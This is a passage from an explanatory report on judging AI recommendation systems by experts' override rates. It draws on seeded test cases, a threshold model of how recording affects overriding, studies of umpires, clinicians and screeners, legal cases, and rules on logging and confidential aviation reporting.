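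### Threat images at airports

Airport security has used seeded cases on a large scale for years. Screeners look at X-ray images of baggage for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear. Like experts checking an AI's recommendations, they have to notice a rare problem among many routine cases. A system called threat image projection adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat and then gets feedback.

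A screener's hit rate is the share of these fake threats that the screener detects, and it corresponds to $h$. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. But a screener can also raise the hit rate by stopping more bags, so an airport needs to track false alarms too. Since almost all ordinary bags are harmless, the share of ordinary bags that a screener stops is a good estimate of $f$.

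A hospital could similarly mix known wrong and known right recommendations into a doctor's ordinary work. The wrong ones would give an estimate of $h$ and the right ones an estimate of $f$. Rearranging the first equation in this section then gives the AI's error rate:

$$e = \frac{\text{override rate} - f}{h - f}.$$

For Hospital A this is $(0.105-0.05)/(0.60-0.05)$, or 10%, and for Hospital B it is $(0.105-0.04)/(0.30-0.04)$, or 25%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

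The estimate needs many seeded cases, especially ones where the recommendation is correct. With 100 such cases at Hospital A, the estimate of $f$ could easily be off by four points in either direction, which would put the estimated error rate anywhere from 3% to 16%.

The seeded errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 of the combined images. After adjusting for how they had picked the images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag or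 suitcase.

The average hit rate at this airport was 88%, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think hit rates probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. They still consider them useful for comparing screeners, since screeners who catch more fake threats also do better on a certification test. A hospital using easy seeded errors would likewise overestimate how well its doctors catch real errors, and so underestimate the AI's error rate. If doctors at Hospital A caught 90% of the seeded errors but only 60% of the real ones, the formula would give an error rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 10%.

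Seeded cases can also make people better at the job. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and an accurate AI's errors are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested seeded cases with students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, the researchers added searches that always contained a target, and 80% of those targets were one particular letter. In the ordinary searches, the students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

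This suggests that a hospital that seeds only overdoses may make its doctors better at noticing overdoses and little else. The students were looking for simple shapes, though, and Becker and colleagues think practice with varied weapons might help people find weapons in general. They also cite research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the system's performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

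If seeding improves detection, it also changes what it measures. If a hospital measured $h$ during a month of seeded cases and then stopped seeding, its doctors might become less vigilant. Seeding at a steady rate would be better, and could also help detect a chilling effect.

Seeded cases are harder to use safely in medicine than at airports. A screener who misses a fake gun lets through a harmless bag, but a doctor who accepts a fake recommendation might give a real patient the wrong drug, so the software would have to cancel the order before it took effect. Seeded cases also leave out errors that a doctor can discover only by talking to the patient. A hospital can easily seed a dose ten times too high, but it would need an actor to play a patient who remembers a rash from penicillin.

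## How being recorded changes the decision to override

The formulas for judging an AI by its override rate use fixed values for $h$, the share of wrong recommendations that experts override, and $f$, the share of right ones they override. Both shares may change once experts learn that someone records and reads their overrides.

The first version of the override threshold included the harm to the patient and one personal downside of overriding. But a record can also change what an expert stands to lose from each kind of mistake, so the extended model below includes that too. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

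Let $A$ be the total cost to the expert of a missed error, including concern for the patient and any blame. Let $B$ be the total cost of a mistaken override, and let $m$ be the burden of any recorded override, right or wrong, such as having to explain it. An expert who gives probability $q$ to the recommendation being wrong overrides when

$$qA > (1-q)B + m, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{B+m}{A+B}.$$

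| Situation | $A$ | $B$ | $m$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the record | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Supervisors ask about every override | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Supervisors also trace missed errors to whoever accepted them | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 43% |

The same log can therefore make experts more or less willing to override, depending on which entries people read and how they respond. In this example, an $A$ of 1.6 would exactly offset the burden of explaining overrides.

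If $m$ is as large as $A$, the threshold reaches 100% and the expert never overrides. This is most likely when little is at stake. A doctor will probably spend two minutes explaining an override that prevents an overdose, but may not bother to explain one that spares the patient an unnecessary blood test.

The model leaves out effort. An expert who expects scrutiny may examine each case more carefully, which would raise $h$ and lower $f$ even if the threshold stayed the same.

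### What a chilled record looks like

Suppose recording raises the threshold in the numerical example, so that $h$ falls from 60% to 40% and $f$ falls from 5% to 2%.

| Per 10,000 recommendations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 600 | 400 |
| Mistaken overrides | 450 | 180 |
| All overrides | 1,050 | 580 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 57% | 69% |
| Missed errors | 400 | 600 |

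The AI makes as many errors as before, but experts now accept 200 more of them. To a manager, this looks like progress, because experts override less and reviewers find a larger share of their overrides justified. A developer who treated the correct overrides as a full list of the AI's errors would think that its error rate had fallen from 6% to 4%, when it is still 10%.

A higher threshold for overriding also removes some of the most useful entries from the log. Experts stop making the overrides they are least sure about, and these probably include many that would correct subtle errors, which were already scarce in the log.

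Whether patients are worse off depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a mistaken override. Of the 470 overrides that disappear, 270 would have been mistaken and 200 correct, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 850 to 780. The higher threshold increases total harm only if a missed error is more than 1.35 times as harmful as a mistaken override. If it is four times as harmful, as in the earlier calculation, total harm rises from 2,050 units to 2,580.

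When overrides become rarer, a hospital can partly tell whether recording has discouraged the experts or the AI has improved. If the AI had improved and the experts hadn't changed, 580 overrides would mean that only about 145 recommendations were wrong, and only 15% of the overrides would be correct. So if overrides become rarer and more accurate, the experts have probably changed. They may have become more reluctant to override or better at recognizing errors, and the hospital would have to review a sample of accepted recommendations to find out which. In the example where recording discourages overrides, the share of accepted recommendations that are wrong rises from 4.5% to 6.4%.

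### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye review

Professional tennis offers a rare chance to compare experts' decisions with the right answer both before and after a review system was introduced. Hawk-Eye, a camera system, estimates where a ball landed with an average error of 3.6 mm. From March 2006, players at some top tournaments could challenge a line call, and a large screen then showed the whole stadium whether the umpires had been wrong. Broadcasters already used Hawk-Eye before then, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, could compare 109 matches without review with 589 matches where players could challenge calls.

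Before review was introduced, umpires were wrong about 13.9% of balls that landed within 100 mm of a line. Their mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or 8%, under review, although the drop isn't statistically significant after adjusting for details such as the ball's speed and distance from the line. The kind of mistake changed more clearly. Umpires called 49% of the closest balls in, up from 42.8%. They made fewer mistakes about balls just inside the line, but their mistake rate for balls up to 20 mm outside it rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about a third.

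Almog and colleagues attribute this shift to what happens after a successful challenge. If the umpire wrongly called the ball in, the review ends the point with the right winner. If the umpire wrongly called it out, play has already stopped and the rally can't resume, so the umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger. That decision often infuriates one of the players.

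The researchers fitted a model in which umpires choose how much attention to pay and how sure to be before making a call. They estimate that once review began, umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out. In the model's equations, the 37% applies only to wrong calls that a player challenges. Players challenged about 45% of the wrong "out" calls, so the average wrong "out" call mattered about 17% more to umpires. If we treat calling a ball out as an override, because it interrupts play, this is like raising $B$ from 1 to 1.17. The threshold would rise only from 50% to 54%, but a small rise matters when many calls are close.

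Review seems to have helped most where umpires could still concentrate harder. On shots other than serves that landed within 100 mm of the line, the mistake rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, or 17%. On serves within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 23%. Umpires know when to look for a serve and roughly where it will land, so they were probably already concentrating hard.

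Umpires took more than a year to shift fully toward calling balls in, so a hospital that looked for a chilling effect after three months might not find one. The shift was statistically significant only in the early rounds of tournaments, where umpires tend to be less skilled.

Umpires are in a different position from doctors who override an AI, because umpires decide first and the machine overrules them in public within seconds. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, points out in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) that final decisions in tennis became much better even where umpires' own calls became worse, because Hawk-Eye corrected the mistakes that players challenged. Doctors who wrongly accept a recommendation have no similar system to correct them.

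The study also lacks a usable comparison group of tournaments that continued without review, so other changes in those years could explain part of the result. But the pool of umpires was stable, and the men's tour didn't use Hawk-Eye to assess them. Embarrassment and arguments on court seem to have been enough to change their decisions, without any threat to their careers.

### Accountability for results

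Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people check automated advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their performance. Skitka shows in *Automation*, a report for NASA, that people without this pressure can often follow wrong advice. Eighty students performed a simplified flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid that told them what to do. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right, but on average they followed 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none.

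In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces errors among people working with an automated aid. Students held accountable for overall performance or for accurate decisions followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions and missed fewer problems that it failed to mention. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues also reported less automation bias among people who felt accountable in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996).

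In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, but not when they were held accountable.

The evidence from professionals is less encouraging. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested trained pilots on airline-style cockpit automation and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this emerged only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also already answer for their performance at work, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little.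 The same could be true of doctors, in which case the student experiments overstate how much a hospital would gain from recording their decisions.

Another reason not to treat these experiments as support for override logs is that the students answered for their results as a whole, including the advice they followed. In the threshold model, this raises $A$ and $B$ together. If both double while $m$ stays at 0.3, the threshold falls from 65% to 57.5%, because the burden of explaining an override is smaller relative to $A$ and $B$. The students also had a reason to check every instruction, whereas a doctor whose supervisor reads only the overrides can avoid questions by accepting everything. Symmetric review, which checks acceptances and overrides at the same rate and with the same consequences, is closer to what the students experienced.

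### Overriding to look skilled

Recording can also make experts override too much if they think overriding makes them look competent. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models an employee who makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an investment will succeed, after seeing an algorithm's prediction. On their own, skilled employees predict more accurately than the algorithm, and unskilled employees less accurately. Employees know how skilled they are but their manager doesn't, and all employees want to look skilled.

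Weitzner proves that the ideal arrangement, in which skilled employees use their own judgment and unskilled ones follow the algorithm, can't last. If only skilled employees overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove that an employee was skilled, so unskilled employees would start overriding too. They would continue until the credit for overriding no longer outweighed the damage to their reputation from being wrong more often.

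In Weitzner's numerical example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled employees 62% and unskilled employees 55%, with equal numbers of each. Under the ideal arrangement, final predictions would be right 61% of the time. Instead, unskilled employees override the algorithm in more than 98% of the cases where they disagree with it, and overall accuracy falls to 58.5%, below the 60% the company would get by using the algorithm alone.

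The override record in this example would be nearly useless. Both groups override about 48% of the algorithm's predictions, so the override rate can't be used to tell who is skilled, and slightly fewer than half of all overrides are correct. Similarly, in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, better and weaker judges overrode about equally often. Weitzner suggests that concern for reputation may partly explain why 90% of those judges did worse than the algorithm, though simple mistakes could also explain it.

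In the threshold model, credit for overriding counts as a negative burden. When $A$ and $B$ are both 1, a burden $m$ of −0.3 lowers the threshold for overriding from 50% to 35%.

The incentive exists only because the manager can compare the employee's prediction with the algorithm's, and an override record provides that comparison. If only the employee saw the algorithm's prediction, the manager couldn't detect an override or give credit for it. Weitzner considers hiding the prediction from managers but doubts this is practical, since developers need to see what their algorithm predicts and managers would lose a way to identify skilled employees. Pay that doesn't depend on performance would also remove the incentive, but it might attract mainly unskilled applicants.

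Weitzner's paper is theoretical and doesn't test any of this on real employees. The employees in the model care only about their reputation, while most doctors also care about their patients. Weitzner expects the problem to be small when decisions are frequent, because managers soon learn who is skilled. That probably covers routine medication alerts, but not a surgeon's occasional disagreement with an AI about a major operation. Weitzner also assumes that the manager eventually sees every outcome. When some outcomes are never seen, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released, employees may take less risk by overriding the AI to look skilled.

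Fear of blame can have a similar effect. According to *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022), managers and other observers may hold people responsible for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust the system. Experts who expect this have a higher $A$, which gives them a reason to override sound recommendations.

### Choices that train an AI

An expert who knows that overrides train the AI may use them to teach it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied a similar situation with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

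In one experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of a share of $10. The researchers told about half of them that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers, defined as $3 or less. A second experiment, with 335 people, included a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, so a wish for better offers later doesn't seem to explain the behavior. However, participants received only 5% of their winnings from one random round, so rejecting a $3 offer on principle cost them at most 15 cents.

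People can keep behaving differently even after their decisions are no longer used to train an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their behavior when they were training an AI. The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer be used for training, but those who had trained an AI before kept up their new behavior. If doctors react similarly, a hospital couldn't restore their old habits just by announcing that it had stopped collecting training data.

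Nobody is sure why people do this. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis), Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the future and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural dislike of unfair offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), a follow-up, gives this some support. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers, including ones that they or other participants would make later. A participant who planned ahead would accept low offers to teach the AI to do the same. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on planning.

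Rejecting an offer is somewhat like overriding a recommendation, so these experiments suggest that training AI on people's choices doesn't always make them more cautious. A doctor who knows that overrides train the software might reject a borderline recommendation on principle, or dismiss a tiresome alert to try to get rid of it. Developers would then be training the system on how doctors want it to behave, which may differ from how they would ordinarily treat their patients.

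Still, the game differs greatly from decisions in a hospital. It has no medically right answer, the participants were strangers playing online for small sums, and nobody would question them about a rejection. The researchers also recorded everyone's answers, including the control group's. They varied only what they told participants about how the answers would be used, so the experiments can't show the effect of recording itself. In the 2023 experiments, people in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them feel watched.

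### Testing for a chilling effect directly

These studies give good reason to expect that experts will behave differently when they know how their decisions will be used, but little basis for predicting whether they will override more or less. None of the studies randomly varied whether professionals' overrides of an AI were recorded.

Recent research on supervising AI systems rarely tests whether being recorded changes the decision to override. For instance, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, varied the arguments that 192 people saw before questioning a chatbot and whether good answers earned them extra money, but not whether anyone recorded their choices. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, notes that most research on accountability concerns dealings between people and that surprisingly little covers modern technology. A direct experiment on recorded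 overrides may exist, but it would be unusual.

A hospital could test this by telling doctors in some departments, chosen at random, that supervisors will read their overrides. It would tell doctors in the other departments that only the software's developers will see theirs, with names removed. Both groups would get the same seeded cases, some with wrong recommendations and some with right ones. If $h$ and $f$ were both lower in the first group than in the second, being recorded for supervisors would probably have raised the threshold for overriding. If $h$ were higher and $f$ lower, the doctors in the first group would probably be checking more carefully.

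The hospital would need about 95 seeded errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in $h$ from 60% to 40%, and about 590 seeded correct recommendations in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in $f$ from 5% to 2%. It would need more of both if each doctor saw several seeded cases, because decisions by the same doctor, or in the same department, tend to be alike. If doctors adapt as slowly as the tennis umpires did, the experiment would have to run for more than a year.

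## What happens when managers and courts use the record

Some of the best field evidence of a chilling effect comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where staff had earlier partly compensated for faulty risk scores. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours there observing and interviewing nine call screeners, who recommend whether to investigate a report, and four supervisors, who make the final decision. The county had been using the scores for about five years.

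### Monthly override counts in Allegheny County

An analytics team at the county holds monthly meetings about how often staff override the mandatory label on reports scored 18 or higher. Staff didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they felt they had exceeded it in some months. One worker said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors told the researchers they sometimes followed a score against their own judgment.

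People may also follow the score more than they realize. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score, and explain, "I have to recommend it". The county's rule didn't require this, because the score was below 18. The pressure to comply seems to have spread to cases the rule didn't cover.

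A supervisor who overrides a mandatory label must write an explanation. The tool's designers wanted this to make people stop and think, and to give staff a way to report bad scores. Staff found it tedious, and some agreed with a high score partly to avoid the extra work. They rarely knew whether anybody read their explanations. When replies came, staff often found them dismissive or even hostile. One worker complained that "we are told why we're wrong". Some stopped giving feedback, and staff believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before.

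In the threshold model, the meetings and the written explanations are part of $m$, the burden of a recorded override. The dismissive replies also matter, because an expert may put up with some extra work if it helps to fix the tool, and these workers had concluded that it didn't.

Supervisors also faced pressure from the other direction, because the caseworkers who carry out investigations complained about being sent to families who didn't need one. Caseworkers can't see the score, so a supervisor who had followed it reluctantly couldn't easily explain the decision to them. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool's recommendations.

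Many of the disagreements arose because the tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years, while staff mostly want to know whether the child is safe now. A supervisor gave the example of a teenager whose only reported problem is skipping school, but who gets a high score because of the family's history with public services. The supervisor could be right not to investigate even if the prediction is accurate. A monthly count of overrides doesn't distinguish such a decision from a careless one.

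Workers who find overriding burdensome can sometimes change the information they enter into the software instead. Hotline staff select the types of allegation in each report, and these affect the score. One worker avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if the allegations might raise the score unfairly. A lower score may not need an override, in which case the log doesn't record the worker's disagreement. The county had told staff little about how the model worked, to prevent this kind of gaming. Staff experimented with the model anyway, for example by leaving a relative out of the calculation and comparing the two scores.

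This study of thirteen volunteers from one office can show that some people felt pressure and acted on it, but not how many decisions changed or whether families were worse off. Staff also gave two explanations for disagreeing less: they had given up on feedback, and they had grown used to the tool.

### The alleged target at naviHealth

Former employees of naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, described an explicit limit, whereas Allegheny's staff were guessing at an unspoken one. naviHealth helps manage nursing-home care for patients leaving the hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long each patient will need to stay by comparing them with a database of six million others. In this report's terms, the predicted stay is the recommendation, and an employee who supports a longer stay is overriding it.

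In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers wanted employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predictions, and later narrowed this to 1%. Former employees said the company disciplined or fired people who missed the target.

A margin of 1% leaves almost no room for judgment. Suppose an employee handles 50 patients with a predicted stay of 16 days each, or 800 days in total. If the target applies to the total, a 3% margin allows 24 extra days and a 1% margin allows 8. One patient who needs another eight days for a slow-healing wound would use up the 1% margin, and the employee could then extend a second patient's stay only by shortening someone else's. If the target applies to each patient separately, a 1% margin allows less than four extra hours per patient.

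Such a target would also spoil the data used to check the algorithm. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will leave around then, and the prediction will look accurate whether or not they were ready to go home.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

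In November 2023 the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued the companies in a federal court in Minnesota. Their *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) repeats the 1% target and the accounts of discipline, but it cites STAT for both, so it isn't independent evidence. The plaintiffs also allege that the company instructs employees not to deviate from the algorithm's criteria, but only "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but don't know it firsthand.

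They also allege that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on their claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients appeal. That figure is almost certainly too high. They say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which is the selective labels problem again. (The 0.2% comes from a report on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance.) A high reversal rate among a few appeals is a good reason to review a random sample of the other denials, but it can't substitute for that review.

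In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth and the families then began exchanging evidence. The ruling decided which claims the law allows, so it didn't establish that managers set the target or punished anybody for missing it.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

To get government-funded care at home, older people in Australia meet an assessor, who enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level and another sets their priority. The assessor can't override either result, so the results are decisions rather than recommendations. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the health department insists the tool isn't AI, because it follows fixed rules and didn't learn from data.

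According to ICT&health's *Australia's aged care algorithm tests human oversight*, assessors had been told that they could use professional judgment when a result didn't reflect somebody's needs, but officials realized shortly before the new home-care program launched that the law didn't allow this. Emails released by the Department of Health (2026) include one headed "Dot points on override", which an official marked as high importance on October 14, 2025. The program began on November 1.

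This is hard to reconcile with what the department told a Senate inquiry. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before that email. Perhaps the people preparing the assessors were never told about it.

On October 26, 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box". The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices. One called for plain-language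 explanations, a way to seek review and public access to the algorithms, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without accepting it, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

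In November a Senate committee went further, calling in an interim report for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the algorithm (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The committee found that faulty scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals and nursing homes too early. It is still unclear how often this happens, because the Ombudsman didn't test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how many people got wrong ones.

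In its defense, the department says it tested the questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023 and used data from more than 200,000 later assessments to refine the funding algorithm. But the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain the testimony, reported by Aged Care Guide, that the government never trialed the algorithm before the rollout.

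Assessors cannot override a result even when they can see that it looks wrong, so the department has no override record. The main evidence of disagreement is the much smaller number of cases in which somebody asked for a review. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while 215 requests were withdrawn and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on, but as with the naviHealth appeals, people who were satisfied with their result had no reason to ask.

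The department could learn much more by having assessors record the level of care they would have chosen. This would give it a second opinion on every case, including those where the assessor agreed, without changing anybody's funding. Some assessors might be too generous, since the money isn't theirs, but reviewers could check a random sample of the disagreements.

There is a reasonable case for limiting overrides. The department says funding is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. If assessors could raise anybody's level, people with persuasive relatives might get more than equally frail people without them. The bail studies also show that professionals' overrides can make decisions worse. But that supports checking overrides rather than banning them, especially when nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong. Yesil's warning about the opposite mistake is also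 fair, since an override wouldn't repair the scoring. The opposition's bill to restore the override passed the Senate earlier in 2026, but Aged Care Insite reports the government moved to shut down debate on it.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Managers can change how they use override records, but a hospital has much less control over what happens in a lawsuit. A patient's lawyer can ask for the records, and a jury that knows how the case ended then has to decide whether the doctor was careless.

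In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as mock jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer on a scan. The researchers varied what an AI had found and measured how many jurors sided with the patient.

| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
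|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Jurors were clearly harsher when the AI had found the problem and the radiologist had mistakenly overridden it. When the AI had missed the problem too, accepting its wrong recommendation protected the radiologist little, if at all. The small differences from the first row could easily be chance, and half or more of the jurors still sided with the patient.

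A radiologist who worries about lawsuits is safest going along with the AI whenever it reports a problem. This worry would make radiologists more reluctant to override the AI's alarms but not its all-clears, because a radiologist who reports a suspicious spot that the AI missed is unlikely to face this kind of lawsuit. Healthy patients would probably get more follow-up scans and biopsies, but some patients would benefit because radiologists would dismiss fewer correct alarms.

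When the researchers also told jurors how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient against the radiologist in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. A hospital that wants to defend its doctors therefore needs to know how often its AI's alarms are false, which it can estimate by reviewing a sample of them.

In a 2026 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, 75% of jurors found fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Jurors may have seen the first reading as proof that the radiologist had looked carefully at the scan.

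Double reading would also improve the override record. If the software stores the first opinion, developers can tell whether a doctor who agreed with the AI had already reached the same view. But double reading takes more time, and it could expose doctors to a new kind of blame. A log might show that a radiologist spotted the bleed, then changed the answer because the AI didn't flag it. The experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge that.

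These figures are better evidence of which way blame shifts than of what real verdicts would be. The participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. The experiments also didn't test whether radiologists change their decisions because of how jurors react. But doctors can be put off by the legal risk even if they misjudge how large it is.

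### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

An override can also become evidence in a criminal trial. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was about to have a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into an electronic medicine cabinet, but Versed didn't appear because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override function, which gives access to a wider range of drugs, typed the same letters and took out vecuronium. That drug paralyzes the muscles, including those used for breathing, and Murphey died after receiving it.

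Vaught overrode a restriction on the cabinet, not a treatment recommendation, and the case involved no AI. But the cabinet recorded who overrode it, when, and for which drug, much as an AI system's log would.

Prosecutors presented the override as one of several signs of recklessness. They also argued that Vaught had ignored warnings, including the one on the vial's cap, and should have noticed that vecuronium comes as a powder while Versed is a liquid. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge later imposed a sentence of three years of probation.

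Vaught's defense was that nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinets every day, partly because technical problems were delaying access to medicines. By the defense's count, staff had overridden them at least 20 times in three days for Murphey's care alone. If so, the override was very weak evidence of carelessness. The same reasoning applies to medication alerts. When doctors override 95% of them, careful and careless doctors will both have logs full of overrides, and a lawyer can find one in almost any case that ended badly.

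The other overrides went unexamined because nothing went wrong or because nobody noticed that something had. A court starts from the injury, so it sees the override that preceded a death but not the hundreds that got patients their medicine on time. Vaught had also reported the mistake promptly and spoken openly to investigators, and prosecutors used those statements at her trial. Many nurses concluded that admitting an error had become dangerous.

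### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The law often forbids deleting override records, even though deletion would keep them from managers and prosecutors. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, which cover high-risk systems such as AI used in hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and many medical devices.

The Act requires companies to design these systems so that the people supervising them can disregard, override or reverse an output. It names automation bias as something those people should be aware of. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A ban like Australia's on overrides would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. However, the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act might not cover a tool like Australia's.

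A high-risk system must automatically record events throughout its life so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The company that supplies the system and the organization that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is long enough to attach the 90-day outcomes that Singh and colleagues want in the override record.

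These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't require every log to contain the expert's reason for an override, and only logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, must identify the people who check the results. A hospital could therefore keep doctors' names apart from the override records it gives to developers. But the Act also doesn't stop managers from using the logs to judge staff, so it gives doctors little protection from the kind of pressure that Allegheny's workers described.

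Even where no law sets a minimum period for keeping records, deleting them is risky once a lawsuit is likely. If an organization destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a US federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavorable to it. Deletion would also leave other evidence in place. In the pneumonia case, the hospital could erase the dismissed recommendation, but the order for doxycycline would stay in the patient's chart, and a lawyer could ask what the software had recommended.

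Deleting the records would also deprive doctors of evidence. A log can show that a radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's answer, or that the AI had been raising false alarms all week. An injured patient may need the same log to prove that a hospital ignored a correct warning. If the hospital deletes records before anyone has reviewed them, developers can't use them to find out why the AI was wrong. It makes more sense to keep the records and limit who can use them and for what. However, a hospital's promise of confidentiality won't stop a court from demanding them unless the law also protects them.

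## How aviation protects reports and flight data

In US aviation, laws and written agreements limit who can see records of a pilot's mistakes and how they can use those records. Three systems collect the information. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from anyone in aviation. Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) take reports from the employees of one company. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) analyzes the data that aircraft record on every flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, has accepted limits on its powers in all three.

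| | ASRS | ASAP | FOQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | NASA | A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA | The airline |
| Who can identify the pilot | NASA staff, until they remove the name | The committee | Usually a "gatekeeper" from the pilots' union |
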